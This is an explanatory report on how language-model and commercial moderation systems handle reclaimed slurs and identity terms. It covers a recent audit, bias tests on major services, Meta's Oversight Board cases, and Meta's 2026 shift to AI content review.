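The larger drop for reclaimed posts does not necessarily show that ShieldGemma followed any of the instruction. If the extra sentence lowered the log-odds of every post by 0.8, a post that started at 0.60 would fall to 0.40, while one that started at 0.95 would fall only to about 0.90 (our own arithmetic). If derogatory posts started with higher scores, they would therefore fall less even though the shift in log-odds was the same for every post.

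The average drop in score also varied by slur. Scores for the n-word fell by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, they fell by 0.02 and 0.05, so they fell more for derogatory posts, the opposite of what was intended. From the overall averages, we roughly estimate that scores for the f-word fell by about 0.2 for reclaimed posts and hardly at all for derogatory ones, assuming that reclaimed posts were spread fairly evenly over the three slurs. The instruction may have worked as intended for only one of the three. Comparing the AUC before and after steering would be a better test than F1, because lowering every post's log-odds by the same amount doesn't change the AUC.

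The researchers wrote a longer prompt for the general-purpose models and Omni-Moderation that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. With this prompt, F1 rose for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Omni-Moderation but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Calling everything reclaimed would give an accuracy of 59%, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation exceeded that, both with the longer prompt.

The longer prompt, which included definitions, changed the models' explanations more clearly than their decisions. Without definitions, the explanations cited details such as emoji, or described a use of the b-word as affectionate or playful. With definitions, they mostly repeated words from the prompt, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", and were largely the same for different slurs. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was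 derogatory. A platform that shows users the model's explanation could therefore give them a fluent restatement of its policy that has little to do with their post.

The longer prompt added both definitions and an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the community that had reclaimed the word. The annotators had made the same assumption, so models given the short prompt were doing a different task from the annotators. The IYKYK annotators' verdicts on the n-word had depended heavily on who they assumed had written a post. The longer prompt changed more labels for the n-word than for any other word, as one would expect if the information about the author caused much of the change. Testing the assumption and the definitions separately could distinguish their effects.

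### What the audit can't tell us about newer systems

WildGuard's result is the most striking but probably the least informative, because its developers built it mainly to judge conversations between users and chatbots, and the audit tested it on free-standing posts. A model built to judge requests may classify any message containing a slur as a request for hateful content. Chance and Chang acknowledge this, but reply that platforms increasingly use such models outside their original setting. A site that used WildGuard to moderate comments would get these errors whatever their cause.

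The audit also counts any "unsafe" label from Llama Guard 3 as a judgment that the slur is derogatory, even if the model flagged the post for a threat or sexual content. This rarely mattered, since nearly all the model's flags were for hate. The paper describes Omni-Moderation as returning scores, but also reports labels and written explanations from it, through an "integrated configuration" that shares a base model with GPT-4o. Its steering results may therefore mostly reflect GPT-4o's behavior.

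The paper also classifies Llama Guard 3 as a system that a prompt can't steer. Hartmann and colleagues describe Llama Guard as a model that takes its policy from the prompt, so the classification may reflect how the audit ran the model rather than what the model can do.

Only 146 of the 300 posts came directly from Twitter. Another 141 came from DynaHate, a collection of texts that annotators wrote to trick a hate-speech classifier, so language models might perform better on ordinary posts.

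The general-purpose models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other three have fewer than ten billion parameters. The gap between GPT-4o and the small models suggests that capability helps, and a stronger model might apply the definitions instead of repeating them. The winning English system in the MultiPRIDE contest used a somewhat newer model and still scored modestly, but annotators also disagreed a lot about those posts.

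### Plain group names in commercial services

The November audit concerns slurs, so it doesn't show whether a language model still penalizes "gay" or "Muslim" in a harmless sentence. The largest test of plain group names in commercial services is older. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024.

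They first measured errors on existing data sets with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. ToxiGen consists of statements about minority groups, many of them machine-written, in which the hate is usually implied. Civil Comments is Jigsaw's collection of comments from news sites.

| Service | ToxiGen, harmless flagged | ToxiGen, hateful missed | Civil Comments, harmless flagged | Civil Comments, toxic missed |
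|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

(The 33.2% for OpenAI doesn't fit its published accuracy of 70.3%, which would imply that it missed about 54%.)

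Perspective had come to flag very few harmless statements about minorities, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. Its good results on Civil Comments deserve less weight, since Jigsaw labelled those comments and may have trained Perspective on them. Google's service, by contrast, flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those (our arithmetic).

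The researchers also tested counterfactual pairs to isolate the effect of the names. They paired each of 34 words for marginalised groups with a word for the corresponding majority group, then swapped the two in 25,738 of the template sentences from the 2018 study and 9,190 sentences from HateXplain, a collection of social media posts.

Words for LGBTQ people raised the scores most, and did so for every service. "Gay" added 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service had the largest single effects, for words referring to Muslims and Jews. Words for women and Black people had comparatively small effects, and words for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. Six years after the Wikipedia study, "gay" still raised scores on the sentences that Dixon and colleagues had published, which any developer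 could have used to check for the problem.

The researchers suspect the usual cause, that most sentences containing "gay" in the training data are labelled hateful. They couldn't check this because the companies don't publish their training data. But they did find that 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing the neutral words they used for marginalised groups were labelled as hate speech, an even higher share than for "gay" in the Wikipedia comments.

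To see which words led to the errors, the researchers used SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words and averages how much each word changes the score. Among the 50 most influential words in the harmless ToxiGen statements that Google's service flagged, 26 were identity terms. Some of this is unavoidable, because nearly all ToxiGen statements name a group. Two of the researchers also read 928 wrongly flagged texts from the five services. Neutral statements that seemed to be flagged only because they named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's errors, between 15% and 20% of Amazon's, Google's and OpenAI's, and 6% of Perspective's. Reclaimed language made up at most 10% of any service's errors. These percentages are shares of errors, so they don't show how often a reclaimed slur gets flagged.

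OpenAI has replaced its moderation model since these tests. Running the same sentence pairs would be an easy way to check the newer model and any language model that a platform plans to use with its own policy.

### Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs

Meta already has a rule like the one Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's prompt. Its *Hateful Conduct* policy bans slurs but allows people to use them about themselves or in an empowering way. The exception applies only when the user's intent is clear, according to *Multiple Case Decision* from the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. People who reclaim slurs can therefore have posts removed because their intent is ambiguous. For example, friends who greet each other with the n-word don't usually explain that they mean it kindly.

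A platform may remove a post that uses slurs even when the post clearly explains why. In November 2021, an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic words that people use to insult men they consider effeminate. The caption said that the user had been abused with one of these words and wanted to take back the words' power, according to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post*. Meta removed the post as hate speech. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) overturned that decision because the user was discussing and condemning other people's use of the slurs, and was using them in a clearly positive context.

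Meta contributed to the problem by giving its Arabic-speaking reviewers guidance in English, which it defended by saying that they were fluent in English. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta translate the guidance into the Arabic dialects its reviewers use, regularly consult the minorities that slurs target, and be more open about how it draws up its lists of slurs for each market. A language model that judges an Arabic post using an English policy in its prompt is in much the same position as those reviewers.

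Similar mistakes have continued. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* describes five posts that the company removed and then restored after the Board asked about them. One was a video from India about a 19th-century revolutionary whose surname is also a caste slur that some Dalits have reclaimed. Meta doesn't specify whether people or software made the original decisions. The cases show that a written exception can fail in practice, but five selected posts are not enough to estimate how often.

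### Meta's AI moderators

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content review during the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that the systems use large language models. Meta promised that they would adapt to slang, code words and "niche subcultures", as they must to recognise reclaimed slurs. But the test results in the announcement covered other problems, such as scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. For sexual solicitation, Meta reported that the AI caught twice as many violations as human teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals against the loss of an account.

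By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta wants language models to handle more than 90% of the review for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

Employees criticised the change in The Guardian on November 25. They described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts that it should leave up (recounted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One employee said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake in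 a difficult case.

Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, and that users can appeal. Both sides could be right, because Meta's figures are averages over all kinds of content. To illustrate with our own numbers, suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 10 of which are wrongly removed posts with reclaimed slurs. If AI wrongly removes 30 such posts but cuts the other 990 mistakes to 840, the total still falls by 13%.

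Neither the employees' accounts nor Meta's figures isolate errors on identity terms or reclaimed slurs, so we don't know whether the switch to language models has made Meta better or worse at handling them. Fewer wrongful removals wouldn't show an improvement if the models also missed more abuse. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment that the nonprofit sent to the Oversight Board in October 2026, cites a juice-box emoji that stands for "Jews" in a video celebrating the Holocaust. A model has to detect abuse like this even when the post doesn't name a group, without removing harmless posts that name one.

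Meta could measure the first half of the problem by sampling posts that qualify for its slur exception and reporting how many its systems remove. The Oversight Board had recommended accuracy checks on such exceptions, including self-referential use, before its decision on the Arabic words.
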